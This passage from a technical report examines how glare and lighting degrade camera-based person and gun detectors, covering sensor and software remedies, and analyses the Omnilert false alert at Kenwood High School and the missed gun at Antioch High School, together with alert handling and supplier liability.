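| Exposure error in the first frame | mAP, exposure set by average brightness | mAP, exposure chosen for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| 4 times | 30.0 | 34.1 |
| 10 times | 26.8 | 33.4 |

The advantage grew with the size of the error, as expected of a method that recovers quickly from a sudden change in light. Onzon and colleagues then put two cameras side by side behind a car's windscreen and drove by day through European cities and several tunnels. Compared with the ordinary method, the new one raised average precision for people from 20.2 to 22.5 and mAP from 28.8 to 32.4.

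Retraining the detector made a bigger difference than changing the exposure method. With ordinary auto-exposure and the smallest exposure error, training on the images with a wide range of brightness raised mAP from 18.9 to 30.9. A site that can't change its camera's exposure control could still benefit from retraining.

The method also smooths its corrections, so each frame closes only a tenth of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale. Reducing the gap to a tenth of its original size takes 22 frames, even if every prediction is correct. That is 0.7 seconds at 30 frames a second but 4.4 seconds at five, almost half the time a person needs to cross the yard. A security camera should therefore either update its exposure more often than it runs the detector or use less smoothing.

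A longer exposure reduces noise but increases motion blur. A person who appears 300 pixels tall and walks across the picture at 1.4 metres a second moves about 8 pixels during an exposure of 1/30 second and 2 pixels during one of 1/120 second. The shorter exposure collects only a quarter of the light. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, found that a version of the 2021 network lengthened the exposure to reduce noise without allowing for blur.

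Yan and colleagues trained their own network to account for blur and chose the image sensor at the same time. On real driving pictures with normal noise and blur simulated in software, their system had an mAP of 0.331, compared with 0.316 for the earlier network and a standard camera. With blur four times as strong, the mAPs were 0.317 and 0.269. Their system used a different sensor, so the improvement can't be attributed to exposure control alone.

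### Sensors with a wider range

A sensor's dynamic range is also given in decibels, but here a factor of ten is 20 decibels, not 10 as with flare. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary sensor covers 60 to 70 decibels in one picture, so the brightest light it can record is about 1,000 to 3,000 times as strong as the faintest. A typical outdoor scene spans about 120 decibels, or a million to one. High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors reach 120 to 140 decibels, though a scene with both the sun and deep shadow can span 180.

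Most HDR sensors combine several exposures. Suppose a coat at the fence produces a value of 60 in a long exposure, while a jacket in the headlights would produce 1,200 but saturates at 255. An exposure one sixteenth as long records about 4 for the coat and 75 for the jacket. The camera can take the coat from the long exposure and the jacket from the short one, so both people stay visible.

HDR cameras cost more and have lower resolution. They also produce errors around moving objects, because a walking person is in a slightly different place in each exposure. HDR can't remove stray light either. In the earlier example of a coat and fence under a veil of glare, it would prevent the saturation but not the larger loss of contrast that the veil causes. Onzon and colleagues point out that such optical effects limit HDR cameras more than sensor noise does. An expensive sensor behind a poor lens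 may therefore be a bad investment.

A camera normally merges its exposures into one picture for human viewers, which can lose details that a detector needs. In a 2024 paper, Onzon and colleagues instead passed each exposure through the early layers of a detector and merged the resulting features. The network learned which exposure to favour at each place in the picture. On driving scenes, this scored 2.7 mAP points higher than detection on a conventionally merged picture. The method requires access to the separate exposures, which a finished security camera may not provide.

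*Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) proposes setting a separate exposure time for each block of 16 by 16 pixels in a single picture. The headlights in the yard could then get a short exposure and the fence a long one, without the delay between captures. This requires a sensor that can control exposure by block, which most existing cameras don't have.

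A modulo sensor avoids saturation by starting again from zero when a pixel is full. With 256 levels, a true value of 300 is recorded as 44. Software can often recover the original from neighbouring pixels, provided their true values differ by less than 128. If two neighbours have true values of 250 and 300, the sensor records 250 and 44, an apparent drop of 206. Because this drop is larger than 128, the software adds 256 to the difference and gets the correct rise of 50. This method fails at the edge of a headlight, where neighbouring values can differ by more than 128. A rise from 250 to 450 is recorded as 250 and 194, and the software leaves the apparent drop of 56 uncorrected.

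*High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* simulated such a sensor on 100 street pictures. These are the F1 scores for the largest YOLOv10 model, which the researchers didn't retrain:

| Brightness multiplied by | Ordinary sensor | Modulo picture, unprocessed | Modulo picture, recovered | No saturation at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44.9 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
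| 2 | 42.2 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 35.4 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 43.9 | 48.1 | 62.3 |

Capture, recovery and detection took 79 milliseconds with the modulo sensor, compared with 66 for an ordinary picture and 136 for an HDR picture made from three exposures. But the strongest test exceeded the sensor's limit by a factor of only four, or 12 decibels. Headlights facing a night camera can exceed it by far more, and recovery fails at their sharp edges. Modulo sensors are therefore promising for moderate overexposure, but these results don't show that they can cope with the headlights of a van at the gate.

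### Removing glare with software

If a camera always scatters light in the same way, software can try to reverse the process. The scattered picture $Y$ is approximately

$$Y=G*X+n,$$

where $X$ is the picture without glare and $n$ is noise. The glare spread function $G$ describes how light from a single point spreads across the sensor, and the symbol $*$ means that the same spreading happens around every point. To measure $G$, Alam and colleagues photographed a 2-millimetre hole in front of a lamp at several exposures. Deconvolution then calculates $X$ from $Y$ and $G$.

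Saturation makes this calculation inaccurate. A headlight with a true value of 25,000 is recorded as 255, so the software calculates about a hundredth of the real amount of stray light and removes almost none of it. Alam and colleagues estimate the true value from areas that should be nearly black, since any light recorded there is probably stray. Their software can then remove more of the stray light, but it can't remove the saturated patch.

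They compared their method with other filters on a small selection of real street pictures:

| Processing | Objects found | People found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| Alam and colleagues' method | 17 | 3 |
| Haze removal, C2PNet | 16 | 2 |
| Haze removal, PFFNet | 14 | 2 |
| Sharpening | 14 | 2 |
| Local contrast enhancement | 13 | 1 |
| Reflection removal | 13 | 1 |

The detector's average confidence was 71 percent with the new method and 61 percent on the unprocessed pictures. But that average gives six kinds of object equal weight and counts a kind that the detector didn't find as zero, so almost the whole gain came from finding one additional bus and one street sign. In laboratory tests, the method did poorly at detection when exposure was low, so a camera should probably use it only in strong glare.

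With every alternative filter in the table, the detector missed at least one person. A filter can make faint contrast easier for a detector to use, but it may also amplify noise or add bright borders around objects, which change the edges that detectors rely on. A human viewer can ignore these side effects and still prefer the processed picture.

Alam and colleagues tried three ways of storing brightness and found that detection was best with the curve normally used for ordinary pictures. They attribute this to the detectors' training on pictures stored that way. A picture can therefore be clearer to a person but less like the pictures the detector was trained on, and only testing the detector can show which effect is stronger.

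Neural networks that remove flare are more powerful but slow. In *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, such a network raised average precision for cars from 0.641 to 0.680. The Ghent researchers consider that result inflated because most of the artificial flares came from the same collection the network had trained on. The network also took 191 milliseconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, nearly all of the 200 milliseconds between frames at five frames a second.

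### Correcting the score instead of the picture

The Ghent study's own method re-ranks the boxes without changing the picture. It starts with an ordinary detector whose threshold is only 0.0001, so that even very weak candidates remain. A network crops the picture to each box and estimates a single number $m$, the impact of flare on that candidate. A much smaller network then combines $m$ with the detector's confidence score $a$.

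The result is a log-likelihood ratio. Let $H_1$ mean that the box contains a real object and $H_0$ that it doesn't. The ratio compares how common a particular pair of $a$ and $m$ is in the two cases:

$$\Lambda(a,m)=\ln\frac{p(a,m\mid H_1)}{p(a,m\mid H_0)}.$$

Suppose that 6 percent of real objects and 3 percent of false boxes have a score near 0.4 and little flare. The ratio is 2, so $\Lambda$ is 0.69. If 2 percent of real objects and 0.4 percent of false boxes have the same score but strong flare, the ratio is 5 and $\Lambda$ is 1.61. The flared candidate ranks higher because flare can explain its low score. The correction can also lower a flared candidate's rank, for example if flare often produces false boxes that look like headlights.

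The system accepts a candidate if

$$\Lambda(a,m)>\ln\frac{P(H_0)}{P(H_1)}.$$

If one candidate in ten is a real object, the limit is $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. Neither candidate in the example would pass, although the flared one comes closer. The new values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so a recorder with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.85 would need new thresholds, or the values would need to be converted to probabilities.

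Nobody knows the two probability distributions in advance, so the small network learns their ratio from labelled boxes. If $u$ is its output, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}e^{-u_i/2}+\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j=1}^{N_1}e^{u_j/2},$$

where the first sum covers $N_0$ false boxes and the second covers $N_1$ real objects. False boxes push the output up and real objects push it down. The two forces balance at $u=\ln\bigl(p(a,m\mid H_0)/p(a,m\mid H_1)\bigr)$, which is $-\Lambda$. Anyone who implements the published formula therefore has to reverse the sign before ranking the boxes.

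Estimating $m$ is harder, since a camera in use never has a clean copy of a flared picture. The Ghent group solved this with a teacher and a student network. They made six flared versions of each of 10,000 street pictures, adding one artificial flare to day scenes and up to six to night scenes. The teacher compared the clean and flared versions of each box and learned, together with the small network, which differences helped to separate real objects from false boxes. The student then learned to reproduce the teacher's value of $m$ from the flared version alone. The researchers then kept the student unchanged while they trained a new small network to work with it. They repeated the process for each class of object.

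These are the average precisions with YOLOv5, which hadn't trained on added flare:

| Class | Original scores | Corrected by the student | Corrected by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.643 | 0.653 | 0.659 |
| Pedestrian | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| Traffic light | 0.519 | 0.540 | 0.543 |
| Bicycle | 0.357 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| Motorcycle | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.282 |

The gains are consistent but small. At a precision of 0.7, the student model raised recall for cars by 0.012, so it found 12 more of every 1,000 cars. The correction took 19 milliseconds per picture for the car class, about a tenth of the time the flare-removal network took.

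The Ghent study also tested the student on 10,000 street pictures without added flare. Average precision rose from 0.663 to 0.674 for YOLOv12 and from 0.679 to 0.705 for RT-DETR, another recent detector. Only a few of these pictures contained natural flare, so RT-DETR's gain of 0.026 is surprisingly large. The student may have learned something useful about the boxes besides flare, such as blur or what a car looks like. Training the same networks on pictures without flare would show how much of the improvement comes from correcting for flare.

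Like any score correction, the method can only re-rank the boxes the detector proposes, so it can't recover a person who has no box. It also has to run before the usual threshold, because first discarding every box that scores below 0.25 would remove many of the people the method could recover.

### Training on bad light and on attacks

Adding difficult pictures to the training set helps when the detector was trained on too few of them. In Xu's experiment, the first 5,000 night pictures raised mAP at night by 10 points. The extra training adds no delay once the camera is running. However, someone has to collect and label the pictures, and the detector may get worse in conditions it used to handle well, especially if the new pictures are artificial. Caracetamol, the remedy for emergency lights, limits this risk by keeping the original detector in a second branch.

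Adversarial training prepares a detector for deliberate attacks. For each training picture, a program searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the detector's error $L$ as large as possible. The training then adjusts the detector's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\bigl(F_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer for picture $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pictures. The inner search makes training much slower, though the finished detector runs at its normal speed.

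Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, measured the effect on detectors for infrared pictures. Their attacks changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 grey levels. These are the mAP figures for YOLOv8 on one collection:

| Training | Clean pictures | Attack on class labels | Blur | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
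| Ordinary | 81.6 | 12.1 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| Standard adversarial training (MTD) | 65.8 | 57.2 | 41.0 | 46.8 |
| A newer method (SALC) | 71.2 | 62.1 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| SALC with the heat rule | 73.9 | 70.6 | 52.4 | 60.7 |

Standard adversarial training restored most of the detector's accuracy under attack but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 16 points. It also made the detector worse on blurred and noisy pictures, which are far more common in security footage than attacks. In infrared pictures, brightness depends on heat, and people and cars usually keep the same order of brightness when the weather changes. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the training so that the detector's predictions fit such stable orders. This heat rule reduced the losses, but accuracy on clean pictures was still almost 8 points lower than with ordinary training.

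All the attacks in the table changed pixels directly. A lamp can change pixels by much more than 8 levels but can't set each one separately, so these figures don't measure how well such a detector would resist real light. Most sites would do better to start with recordings of their own yard in bad light than with adversarial training.

### Infrared cameras

A second camera helps if it still works when the first one fails. The chance that both miss a person is

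$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{visible misses})\times P(\text{infrared misses}\mid\text{visible misses}).$$

Suppose a visible-light camera and an infrared camera each miss 10 percent of people. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of people go undetected by both. If the infrared camera misses 60 percent of the people the visible-light camera misses, perhaps because fog affects both, 6 percent go undetected.

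Raising an alarm when either camera detects someone gives the low miss rates above, but it also produces the false alarms of both cameras. Requiring both cameras to agree removes many false alarms, but if their misses are independent, the system would miss 19 percent of people, almost twice as many as one camera alone.

Thermal cameras record heat radiation, at wavelengths of about 8 to 12 micrometres, and need no lamp. Visible headlight glare should therefore affect them very little. They work less well when a person is about as warm as the background, such as a wall on a warm evening. Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, note that thermal cameras are usually bulkier, more expensive and lower in resolution than other cameras.

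Short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras work at about 1 to 2.5 micrometres and, like ordinary cameras, mostly record reflected light. The sun and halogen headlights emit strongly at the shorter of these wavelengths, so they could blind both a SWIR camera and a visible one. White LED headlights emit very little at those wavelengths, so a SWIR camera at the gate may help more against LED headlights than halogen ones.

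Mehra and colleagues compared two SWIR cameras with a visible one in a chamber that produces artificial rain and fog. The scene always contained the same person and the same car. These are the F1 scores of YOLOv8, which had trained only on visible pictures:

| Weather | Visible | SWIR, Xenics | SWIR, SVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Rain | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

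In fog, one SWIR camera, the Xenics, found 110 of 174 objects, slightly more than the visible camera's 103. A pair would miss only the objects that both cameras missed, which could be anywhere from 0 to 64. Adding the SWIR camera would therefore have recovered at least 7 of the 71 objects the visible camera missed, and possibly all of them. The experiment didn't include glare, so it doesn't show whether a SWIR camera would help against headlights.

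Attackers can fool infrared detectors too. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers did so with heat-emitting bulbs, clothing that masks body heat in a pattern, and infrared patches that worked on both pedestrian and vehicle detectors. Adding an infrared camera makes the system harder to defeat, because an intruder would have to fool both cameras at once, but it doesn't make the system immune.

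### Reporting a blinded camera

A detector returns the same empty list for an empty yard and for a completely white picture. The system can distinguish the two by reporting "view unreliable" as a third result, alongside "person" and "no person". The detector still misses anyone in the yard when the picture is white, but the operator knows that the lack of an alarm doesn't mean the yard is empty.

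Esfahani and Wang propose a similar check for robots and vehicles. When their network finds glare, the vehicle should rely more on its other sensors and ignore visual details from the affected area. The Ghent study also suggests using its flare estimate to tell a vehicle where its camera can't be trusted. As described, though, the method calculates that estimate only for candidate boxes, so it gives no warning where glare has removed every candidate. Running the flare network on a fixed grid of squares would close this gap, but the network would first need training and testing for that purpose.

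A fixed camera has an easier option because its background is known. The software can store the edges of the fence, gate and shed for day and night, and check whether they are still visible in each part of the picture. If the fence disappears from the picture, a person in front of it could too. The software should also look for saturated patches, since glare may cover a person without covering any of the stored edges.

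Such a check will produce false warnings. Suppose that glare blinds the camera for 1 percent of the day, and that the software checks once a minute, recognises 95 percent of blinded views and wrongly reports 2 percent of clear ones. It would then give about 14 correct warnings and 29 false ones a day. Waiting until the problem has lasted a few seconds would prevent warnings about brief disturbances, and a tracker's persistence rule can keep the track of a person it has already detected for some of that time. But a longer wait also gives an intruder more time, so the delay should be shorter than the time needed to cross the blinded area.

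## What these failures mean for security monitoring

Two incidents at American high schools show what can happen when a detector makes errors. Both schools used software from Omnilert, which searches video from existing security cameras for visible guns. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police handcuffed four students after a false alert. At Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, the software gave no alert before a student opened fire. Lighting may have contributed to the false alert at Kenwood, but nobody has shown that it contributed to the lack of an alert at Antioch.

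### The false alert at Kenwood

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice. He had been eating Doritos, and the software mistook something in his hand for a gun. The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the school district an alert |
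| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students later sued, and *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. Within days of the incident, Allen had given a similar account of his own treatment to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. The police told the Banner that the officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

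Omnilert's spokesperson attributed the error to unusual lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The spokesperson said the picture still looked like a gun to most people, but Allen, who had seen it, said it looked like a bag of chips.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and emphasized different factors. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag. An object stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. However, *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties, so the two explanations overlap.

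Light plausibly contributed, because shiny packaging produces specular highlights. But Omnilert declined to share the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders couldn't judge how much the light mattered. A fair test would compare footage of a shiny bag and a matt one, held in the same positions and filmed with the same camera at the same time of evening.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes only moving objects, not race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes bias played a part. The inspector general's reason doesn't settle the matter, because a detector can make more errors with some groups even if it isn't given information about who belongs to them. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would provide better evidence.

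### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Whatever caused the detector's error, the district's reviewers corrected it within two minutes. The alert had gone to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police, and the armed response followed because the correction didn't reach all of them.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and zoomed in on the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal said they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

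The district says administrators should have contacted its central security office instead. It also says it trained them before switching the system on, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because the district provided no attendance records. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the district loses control of the alert once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025.

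On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials in the county's circuit court. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* gives their lawyers' account of the case. The students allege that Omnilert was negligent, that school officials lacked adequate procedures for false alerts, and that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such software until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

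### The missed gun at Antioch

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire with a handgun in the cafeteria at Antioch. He killed a 16-year-old student and wounded others before killing himself. The district had introduced Omnilert in all its schools almost a year earlier, and the system was running that day.

The district and Omnilert have given different reasons for the missing alert. District officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun wasn't visible to them. According to WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company later said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which pointed at a different part of the room. The company also believed the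 gunman had kept the gun hidden until the shooting.

If the camera pointed elsewhere, no change in lighting or threshold would have helped. If the gun was in view but far away, the picture may have contained too little detail. When a person is 60 pixels tall, a 20-centimetre handgun is only about 7 pixels long. A detector that shrinks the frame to a third of its width, as in the earlier YOLO example, would have to recognise a gun about 2 pixels long.

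The same cafeteria camera detected police officers' guns after the shooting. Omnilert takes this as proof that the system was fully functional. The detections show that the software was running, but guns held in full view are easier to detect than a handgun that is distant or partly hidden.

A working detector might also have had little time to help. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that gunmen usually keep their weapons hidden until just before they shoot, leaving almost no chance to intervene. Fraser says the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a gun. The district believes the system would have helped in an attack like the 2023 shooting at Nashville's Covenant School, where the district says the attacker carried the weapon openly. Marlow and the district can both be right, because they are describing different kinds of attack.

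Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman wounded, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about serious limits of its system and failed to disclose them. He lists lighting among these limits, along with camera placement, distance and the visibility of the weapon. These conditions can cause a miss, but the list isn't evidence that poor lighting caused this one, and neither the district nor Omnilert has blamed the light. Omnilert had not answered the complaint in court when WPLN News covered the case, and Matthews reported in November 2026 that the allegations remained unproven.

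### Seven false alerts a day

A false-alert rate that sounds very low for one camera can cause daily problems in a large system. If each of 7,000 cameras gives one false alert every 1,000 days, the system as a whole gives

$$7{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=7$$

false alerts a day. A camera that analyses five frames a second goes through 432 million frames in 1,000 days, so even this rate requires the detector to be extremely reliable on ordinary pictures.

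Baltimore County says it has over 7,000 cameras connected to Omnilert, while the inspector general counted 9,500. The system sent the district thousands of alerts between November 2023 and November 2025. If it sent 3,000, for example, that would be about four a day. Omnilert's monitoring service had already filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, so in that case the software would have flagged about 75,000, or roughly 100 a day.

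Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. Matthews points out that some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software's error rate is lower than the one implied by the students' complaint, which counts all the others as false positives.

Real guns are so rare that most alerts would be false even with a very good detector. If a real gun appeared once a year and the detector always found it, seven false alerts a day would still produce 2,555 false alerts for that one correct alert. The complaint alleges that the software gave the object at Kenwood a 90 percent probability of being a gun. With so many false alerts for each real gun, treating that score as a nine-in-ten chance would require evidence that objects scored at 90 percent usually are guns.

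Raising the detection threshold reduces the number of false alerts, but it also discards real objects, especially those whose scores glare has lowered. Suppose that the logits for real guns follow a bell curve around 3.5 in ordinary light, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and that glare lowers each of them by 2. With invented figures for the false alerts, the trade-off might look like this:

| Threshold | False alerts a day | Guns found in ordinary light | Guns found in glare |
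|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7 | 99.5% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 98% | 63% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 93% | 42% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 removes six false alerts a day, but the detector then misses about 7 more of every 100 guns in ordinary light and 40 more in glare. The higher threshold also wouldn't have prevented the Kenwood alert if the software really gave that object a score of 0.90.

An operator could raise the threshold only on the cameras that cause the most false alerts, leaving the rest of the system as sensitive as before. But those cameras may be the ones that face windows, wet paving or lamps, where glare makes real objects score low. Raising the threshold there could discard those objects along with the false alerts.

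At half a minute each, the seven false alerts take three and a half minutes a day to review, so saving staff time is a weak reason to raise the threshold in this example. Reviewers' mistakes matter more. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false alerts, the police would respond to about 26 false gun reports a year.

### Misses leave no record

The false alert at Kenwood left a picture, a list of recipients, a minute-by-minute timeline and police body-camera footage, but a missed detection leaves none of these records. If someone carries a gun past a camera without triggering an alert and later takes it home, the system's log looks the same as on a day without a gun. People learned of the miss at Antioch only because of the shooting.

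Operators can therefore use their alert log to estimate the system's precision but not its recall. When someone raises the threshold, for example, the log shows fewer false alerts but doesn't show any additional misses.

The head of school security in Charles County, Maryland, told the Banner that the county's Omnilert system had produced no false positives. He also described alerts about students with toy weapons, so he must not be counting those as false positives. The number of false positives also doesn't measure how many guns the system missed, since a system that never sent an alert would have no false positives either.

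Staged crossings in different lighting, as in the site tests described earlier, are the most direct way to find misses. A second sensor can also help during normal operation. Suppose that in one month a yard camera records 120 people entering, a sensor on the gate records 100, and 90 appear in both logs. The camera has recorded 90 percent of the people known from the gate sensor. If the two devices fail independently, the same share should apply to everyone, which gives a total of

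$$\frac{120}{0.90}\approx 133$$

people. The camera therefore missed about 13, although the gate sensor's log reveals only 10 of them. If both devices tend to fail in the same conditions, such as heavy rain, the estimate is too low.

Watching recordings that triggered no alerts is much less practical. A system with 7,000 cameras produces 168,000 hours of video a day, so checking 1 percent of it at normal speed would take 210 people working eight hours each. Operators can narrow the search by choosing the cameras and hours with the worst light, where misses are most likely.

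### An intruder who chooses the moment

As in the earlier example of the yard, an average miss rate can badly understate the risk from someone who waits for the worst light. Let $w_c$ be the share of time that lighting condition $c$ lasts, and $m_c$ the chance that the system misses a person or object in it. The overall chances of a miss are

$$\text{random visitor: }\sum_c w_c m_c,\qquad\text{visitor who chooses: }\max_c m_c.$$

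In the threshold example, suppose glare affects the camera 1 percent of the time, about 14 minutes a day. With a threshold of 0.60, the system misses 0.7 percent of guns carried past at random times and 18 percent of those carried past during the glare. With a threshold of 0.85, it misses 7.6 percent and 58 percent.

This difference also affects which improvements are worth paying for. A lens hood or an extra lamp that reduced the miss rate in glare from 18 to 5 percent would lower a random visitor's chance of being missed by only 0.13 percentage points, so it would look almost worthless in an evaluation based on averages. But it would prevent more than two thirds of the misses when someone waits for the glare.

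An intruder can choose a place as well as a time, and the detector will miss every weapon in places where no camera runs it, whatever the light. According to Omnilert, about three quarters of Antioch's cameras did not run the detector, though neither its statement nor the published accounts of Henin's lawsuit suggest that the gunman chose his position for that reason. School districts usually run the detector on only some of a school's cameras, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). The licence costs 100 to 300 dollars per camera each year, so covering 7,000 cameras would cost between 0.7 and 2.1 million dollars a year.

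To exploit these failures, an intruder needs to know where the system is weak. Some Maryland school districts have stopped advertising their camera-based systems, which makes it harder to find out which cameras run the software. Secrecy does less to hide glare, because anyone who visits the site can see where the low sun or a car's headlights shine into a camera. But visitors can't see how the detector responds, so they may still misjudge where it will fail.

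Nobody alleges that anyone aimed a light at a camera at Kenwood or Antioch, so neither school case documents a security breach caused by deliberate glare. Researchers staged the attacks in the earlier studies of emergency lights, projectors and shadows. Their results make such a breach credible, but they don't show that an intruder has ever carried one out.

Real cases of deliberate glare would also be difficult to recognise. If a car's headlights hide someone who climbs a fence, the recording may show only a white patch and the alert log would be empty, whether the driver parked there on purpose or by chance. Finding few known cases would therefore be weak evidence that deliberate glare is rare, though the experiments don't provide any evidence that it is common.

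### Human review

Human reviewers can reject false alerts, but they never see a missed detection. If $R$ is the detector's recall and two reviewers in turn pass on shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the real alerts, the recall of the whole system is

$$R_{\text{system}}=R\times a_1\times a_2.$$

If a detector has a recall of 0.90 and two reviewers in sequence each forward 98 percent of the real alerts they receive, the system's recall is 0.86. Adding another reviewer can reduce false alerts but cannot raise recall.

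At Kenwood, two reviews of the same alert reached different conclusions. Omnilert's monitoring staff saw what looked like a gun in the picture and passed the alert on. The district's reviewers, who also received a short video, decided within two minutes that there was no gun. It is unclear why they disagreed, but video can help when light has caused the error, because a highlight on a bag shifts or disappears as the hand moves, while a gun keeps its shape.

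The monitoring service costs Baltimore County 560,000 dollars a year. It keeps most of the software's errors from reaching the district, but the 96 percent of alerts it filters out could include real guns. Glare makes this more likely, because the reviewer sees the same picture that confuses the detector. A reviewer who can't tell what a washed-out picture shows should look at another camera or ask someone on site before cancelling the alert.

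Sending alerts to more people also increases the chance of a mistaken police response. With seven false alerts a day and 15 recipients, people receive about 38,000 false notifications a year. If recipients overlook the cancellation and call the police once in every 10,000 notifications, that causes almost four mistaken responses a year. With three recipients, it would cause fewer than one. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. Charles County sends alerts only to its security team.

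Sending alerts to fewer people also leaves fewer to respond if a real alert arrives while the security team is busy. The Maryland Center for School Safety notes that districts send alerts to several people for this reason. Baltimore County already distinguished between staff who decide on an alert and staff who receive it only for information, but the principal was still able to trigger a police response. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants dispatchers to check whether an alert is still active before they send officers, and wants the dispatch system to record cancellations automatically. With these measures, districts could keep the additional recipients, and an outdated alert would be less dangerous.

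Body-camera footage described in WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* suggests that some officers doubted the alert. According to the students' complaint, one officer said after the searches, "It's the Omnilert." By then, the police had handcuffed the students. The Lawyers' Committee argues that an automated alert alone should never justify a stop or search, and that dispatchers should tell officers when a call began with one.

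Better handling of alerts would make another incident like Kenwood less likely, but it wouldn't help in a case like Antioch, where reviewers had no alert. The blinded-view warnings described earlier could at least help staff recognize when glare has made a camera unreliable, though they wouldn't reveal a gun that the camera was never pointed at.

### Who has to disclose the limits

The supplier, installer and buyer each know something the others may not. The supplier can measure how distance and light affect the detector. The installer sees where each camera points and which lamps or windows it faces. The buyer decides how many cameras to cover, what an alert should trigger and how much risk to accept.

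Henin's lawsuit may clarify what American suppliers have to tell their customers. The lawyer Timothy Pastore explains in Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) that Omnilert could be liable for failing to disclose limits it knew about, even if its software worked exactly as designed. Henin also accuses Omnilert of misleading marketing. The company had advertised "unparalleled reliability" and the ability to detect guns "before a shot is fired". According to Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, it had also claimed that such detection could have mitigated or prevented the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

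After the shooting, Omnilert reportedly removed references to reliability from its website and added a warning about false alerts. Henin's lawyers call this an implicit admission. Pastore doubts that the court will accept it as evidence of liability, because American courts generally exclude evidence of improvements made after an accident so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The warning covers only false alerts, so buyers can't use it to judge when the system might miss a gun.

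Henin accuses System Integrations of negligence in installing, configuring and positioning the cameras. Omnilert says the district chose the cameras, though the lawsuit names only the two companies. If the district didn't know how little the software could detect from those cameras, part of the responsibility could fall on whoever should have warned it. If it knew and accepted the gaps to save money, the case against the companies would be weaker. The contract and the installer's advice could help show which account is closer to the truth.

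Regulators can also act on exaggerated claims without waiting for an injured person to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes walk-through weapon scanners, of falsely claiming that its system detected all weapons, and Evolv settled the case. The Nashville district began installing Evolv's scanners at Antioch after the shooting.

Public guidance has started to warn school districts about some limits. The Maryland Center for School Safety states that no weapon detection system is completely accurate, that performance depends heavily on configuration, and that camera software can't identify an object that isn't visible to the camera. These warnings are correct but too general to guide camera placement. The warning about visibility, for example, doesn't spell out that glare can hide a gun in front of the lens.

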